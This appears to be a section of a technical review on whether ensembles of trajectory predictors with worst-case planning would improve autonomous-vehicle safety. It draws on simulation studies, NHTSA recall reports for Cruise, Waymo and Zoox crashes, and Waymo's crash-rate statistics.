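HAICU had the largest displacement error and drove best. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for planners that use the whole predicted distribution, the quality of that distribution predicts driving performance better than point accuracy does. The comparison between the two learned predictors supports this, but the constant-speed predictor does not fit. Its distribution was worse than Trajectron++'s by a factor of hundreds, yet it drove much better, so neither measure ranks the three predictors in the order of their driving scores. Shah and colleagues note that cars in many nuPlan scenes move at a nearly constant speed, which would help the constant-speed predictor.

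Other details also weaken the conclusion. The standard measure of calibration error was almost the same for all three, at 0.13 to 0.14, so it cannot explain the gaps. It is also unclear why HAICU's distribution was better, because nuPlan lacks the object probabilities that HAICU takes as extra input. With forecasts of only three seconds, the driving scores were 0.64, 0.72 and 0.70, too close to separate given their margins of error.

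Shah and colleagues then scaled the predicted uncertainty up or down before passing it to the planner. HAICU's driving score was 0.73 with its original uncertainty and 0.77 when they reduced the variances to a third, a difference within the margin of error. The score fell to 0.64 when they multiplied the variances by five. Driving with Trajectron++ also got worse with larger variances. These results are relevant to ensemble size because adding members under the worst-case rule, like increasing the variances, enlarges the area that the ego vehicle must avoid.

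With a quarter of the original variance, the HAICU planner made 70 percent of the human driver's progress along the route instead of 60. But its average time to collision, the time left before a crash if nobody changed speed, fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. The simulated left turns showed the same trade of safety for speed. Here, though, doubling the variance also lowered the time to collision, to 1.8 seconds with wide margins of error, instead of increasing the safety margin.

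### Spread of forecasts and the kind of scene

Whether a wide spread of forecasts is useful may depend on the situation. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictor mainly has to be accurate on a motorway, while at a junction it should cover every manoeuvre that another driver might plausibly make, so that the planner can prepare for each. They ran 9,059 nuScenes scenarios in closed loop, using a planner based on Werling and colleagues' method and six forecast paths per road user. For each predictor, they compared its forecast score in each scenario with how well the car drove there, measured by collisions, comfort and travel time.

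Lower displacement error was associated with slightly worse driving. The correlation between accuracy and driving quality was between −0.34 and −0.40 for the three learned predictors, MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer. Accuracy had almost no correlation with collisions alone (0.02 to 0.12).

Those figures compare different scenes, so they mix predictor quality with scene difficulty. A queue of crawling cars is easy to forecast and slow to drive through, and enough scenes like that would produce a negative correlation even if better forecasts always helped. The result therefore can't show that improving a predictor is pointless. Testing that requires changing the predictor while keeping the scenes the same, as Shah and colleagues did.

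The spread of the six paths was no more reliable on its own. Da and colleagues measured it as the area of an ellipse fitted to the forecast positions. A wider spread correlated with better driving for AutoBot (0.61) and with worse driving for MTR and Wayformer (−0.59 for both).

They then trained a small network to estimate how critical a scene is from the movements of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. Their combined score gives more weight to spread in critical scenes and more to accuracy in calm ones. It was the only measure that correlated positively with driving quality for all three predictors, but the correlations were weak (0.18 to 0.27), so the score explains at most about 7 percent of the variation in driving quality.

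The spread in this study comes from a single predictor, whereas an ensemble could add manoeuvres that one network leaves out. If Da and colleagues are right, these additions would probably help most at junctions, where missing a manoeuvre is dangerous, and help little on an open motorway, but they did not test an ensemble.

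## Crashes, recalls and road records: what deployed cars show

Driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads in the United States, and some of their crashes began with a wrong forecast. The most detailed accounts are in the recall reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect. Companies file them even when a software update has already fixed every car. Because the companies write the reports, the reports describe the wrong forecast and the crash but not the design of the predictor. In the three oldest reports discussed below, the field for the cause of the defect contains only "NR", for "not reported".

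### An oncoming car in the wrong lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was hit while making an unprotected left turn. Cruise described the crash in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h), above the 25 mph (40 km/h) limit, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The oncoming driver instead left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. Gizmodo reported two injuries.

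After the crash, Cruise turned off unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where its cars drove. On 6 July it installed new software with better forecasts, then gradually allowed the turns again. Cruise determined that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. The police found the other driver most at fault.

Once the Cruise car was in the junction, the worst-case rule would probably not have helped. If one ensemble member had predicted that the oncoming car would turn right and another that it would go straight, driving on would have been unsafe under the first prediction and stopping unsafe under the second. Disagreement between the members could have helped earlier, when the Cruise car could still wait outside the oncoming lane.

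It is unclear whether the members would have disagreed that early. Most cars in a right-turn lane turn right, so every member would learn to expect a right turn. But the oncoming car's speed suggested that it might not turn. A car limited to 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration can take a curve with a 10-metre radius at no more than about 9 m/s, half the oncoming car's speed. The driver could have turned right only after braking hard. A member that had learned this might have forecast a straight path, whereas a reachable set would have included that path.

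Cruise counted one incident of this kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. At the collision rate of the two-model planner in the Tsinghua simulations, that many turns would have produced nearly 1,000 crashes. The researchers deliberately generated difficult situations, so their collision rates are useful for ranking planners but not for predicting how often a car would crash on the road.

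### A bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible coupling. The impact was at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report, and nobody was injured. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains the error. The software detected both sections while the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the front section was moving forward and pulling the rear with it. The bus was slowing down, and the Cruise car braked too late.

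A software release in January 2023 had introduced the fault, and Cruise updated all 300 cars within two days of the crash. In The Star's *GM's Cruise recalls 300 self-driving vehicles to update software after bus crash* (2023), Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", and the situation was unusual only because of what the car could see.

An ensemble might well have made the same mistake. If the fault was in how the software tracked the hidden section, every member would have received the same wrong information and forecast that the bus would keep moving. A predictor that used only the visible rear section could have forecast that the bus would slow. Cruise's report does not identify the component at fault, so either outcome is possible.

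In the third case, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind touched the pickup, and the tow truck drove on. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes them to an incorrect forecast of how the towed vehicle would move, but does not give the forecast itself. It updated its 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

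The second collision suggests that the error was systematic. Both cars belonged to a fleet that Waymo updates with common software, so they were probably using the same predictor on the same scene. The collisions therefore do not show that an ensemble would have made the same error. Separately trained networks might have disagreed about such a strange arrangement of vehicles, or they might all have predicted that the pickup would move like an ordinary one.

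### A forecast that was too confident

The crash that best matches the problem ensembles are meant to solve happened in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car was edging out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. The robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted the car would keep moving forward, but the car stopped and the two collided (Carrier Management, 2025). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blames an "inaccurately confident" prediction, which it found could cause a collision only at speeds above 40 mph. Nobody was injured, and Zoox had updated all 270 cars by 17 April.

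A simplified version of the choice shows what a second forecast could have changed.

| Robotaxi's action | If the other car pulls out | If the other car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Continue in lane | collision | clear |
| Steer right | clear | collision |
| Brake hard in lane | clear | clear |

A planner that relies entirely on the "pulls out" forecast can either steer or brake, and steering may lose less time. If even one ensemble member forecasts a stop, the worst-case rule leaves only braking. At 40 mph a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, so the members would have to disagree while the robotaxi was still farther away than that. They may not have disagreed at all, since they could all have been overconfident in the same wrong forecast.

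The Zoox car crashed because it followed its forecast, which was the more alarming of the two possibilities. Using a single pessimistic predictor therefore can't replace checking each path against both possibilities.

### What the companies disclose

To find out whether an ensemble would have prevented any of these crashes, engineers would have to train several copies of the predictor used at the time and run them on the car's sensor data. The recall reports contain neither the predictors nor the data. None of the four reports mentions an ensemble or a worst-case rule, so the cars may already have been using one when they crashed.

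Waymo's onboard check of each trajectory could work with one main model or several separately trained models, so it does not show whether the cars use an ensemble. The research on worst-case planners does not show this either, because Zhou, Filos, Shao and their colleagues obtained their results in simulators or from recordings, not with real vehicles.

In these recalls, the companies corrected forecasting errors by changing the software after the first crash. The change took two days for the bus, nine for the Zoox robotaxi and about a month for the other two. An ensemble would be most useful in the first encounter, before anyone knows that the predictor has a weakness.

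### Recalls since late 2025

In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The fault came from software released in August 2025 with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified its own car as being in the way, and the feature made it move. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions. Its fix gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of the way.

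The worst-case rule would not have corrected this, because driving past the bus can be illegal even when no ensemble member predicts a collision. Both this fault and the one behind the articulated-bus crash came with software updates. If engineers trained five copies of a changed predictor, all five would contain the change.

Two other recalls, both from Zoox, concern perception more than forecasting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a car that could lose track of a person right beside it, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis that might fail to detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes. An ensemble of trajectory predictors could not have produced differing forecasts about the person or the smoke, because they were missing from its input.

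Two more recalls concern the car's own decisions. Zoox cars crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). Waymo cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when its cars entered freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area cars drove between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

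The second reason concerns the worst-case rule. A planner that treats every forecast collision as infinitely bad, but only mildly penalizes leaving its normal path, may drive through a row of cones to avoid a forecast collision. Each added ensemble member can rule out more paths in the open lanes, which makes the planner more likely to choose the path through the cones. Waymo does not describe the hazards its cars were avoiding, so this is a possible failure of the rule, not an explanation of the incidents.

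Despite the June fix, Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that were closed for construction. California barred the cars from its freeways that month. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the state's motor vehicle department as calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." The department also described a car that tried to get past a police vehicle holding back traffic.

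Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November covering its 4,488 driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns a closed-lane fault, and the second concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still working on a remedy.

A forecast may have played a part in one other case. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit and injured a child (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Opening an investigation does not establish a cause, so it is too early to attribute this crash to an error of forecasting, perception or speed.

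### Waymo's crash rate

Recalls describe individual failures but not how often cars crash. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers, which its own researchers produce from the crash reports that NHTSA requires. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 180 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo counts all injury crashes involving its cars, regardless of fault.

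The human figures come from police records. Waymo raises them to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The figures exclude freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
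| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, supports the overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally report to the police. It gives Waymo a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81 percent below for injury crashes. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the gap between cities may partly reflect differences in which crashes count as reportable. IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise or Zoox because companies do not have to disclose their mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily.

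These figures compare a complete system with human drivers, so they don't show how much a trajectory predictor, an ensemble or any other single component contributed. Waymo's cars also have sensors that human drivers lack, are never drunk or distracted, and can get help from remote staff. In Wilkins's article, a Waymo spokesperson attributes the improvement to fewer crashes from "human impairment, distraction, or error." A car with an ordinary single predictor would also avoid many of those crashes.

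Isolating the effect of one component would require driving two versions of the software, identical except for that component, in the same places. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If an ensemble halved that rate, each version would need about 70 million miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it cut the rate by a tenth, each would need about 2.2 billion miles, eight times what Waymo had driven in total.

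### Caution as a cause of crashes

A car whose planner brakes for an unlikely danger may be hit from behind. NHTSA's investigation, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), found that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have reacted "over-cautiously" and recalled the software.

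Zoox describes two of the collisions, which happened four days apart in April 2024 with safety drivers on board. In Las Vegas, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcycle trying to overtake hit it from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcycle came up quickly from behind and moved across the lane. The software wrongly forecast a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. This false alarm caused the crash, and under the worst-case rule one odd ensemble member could cause the same kind of false alarm.

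Cruise recalled the software of 1,194 cars for a similar reason. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) names three possible causes of unexpected braking, including a wrong forecast of a vehicle or cyclist following closely. Cruise listed eight collisions that might be related. It disputed NHTSA's view that a recall was necessary and argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

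The Washington Times (2024) reports that NHTSA's investigators analysed 7,632 incidents at Cruise and found 10 collisions, or one in about 760. If those incidents are typical hard stops, a more cautious planner that makes about 760 extra hard stops for each collision it prevents would cause as many collisions as it prevents. In the simulated left turns, the sixth to tenth predictors added far fewer stops, about 100 for each unsafe plan they prevented. However, an unsafe plan often does not end in a crash, so the number of extra stops per prevented collision would be higher. On the other hand, waiting at the line before a turn is gentler than braking hard in moving traffic.

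Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of their injury crashes, while the share for human drivers is about a sixth. The other vehicle probably ran into the Waymo car in most of Waymo's cases, because the IIHS study found that Waymo cars rear-ended others 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Waymo's total for front-to-rear injury crashes is still about half the human figure, so its driving style has not made them more common.

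But Waymo has little left to gain at intersections, where its cars had only 15 injury crashes. If extra caution prevented all 15, a 17 percent rise in front-to-rear crashes would cancel the benefit, assuming no other crash types changed. A company whose cars still crash often at intersections could gain more.

A car that stops and stays stopped creates other risks. When NHTSA (2022) opened its Cruise investigation, it warned that stalled cars could delay emergency vehicles and lead other drivers to swerve into bike lanes or oncoming traffic. NHTSA did not have a count of the incidents, but a copy of the document in the AI Incident Database lists San Francisco's transport agencies among the sources of the reports. GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024) reports that none of the stalled-car incidents NHTSA eventually reviewed had led to a crash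 or injury.

Stalled cars are the closest real-world counterpart to the deadlocks that Zhou and colleagues expect from worst-case planning, but a car can also stall for reasons unrelated to its forecasts, such as a sensor fault. The complaints are therefore evidence of how stalled cars affect other people, but not of how often worst-case planning over an ensemble would cause a stall.
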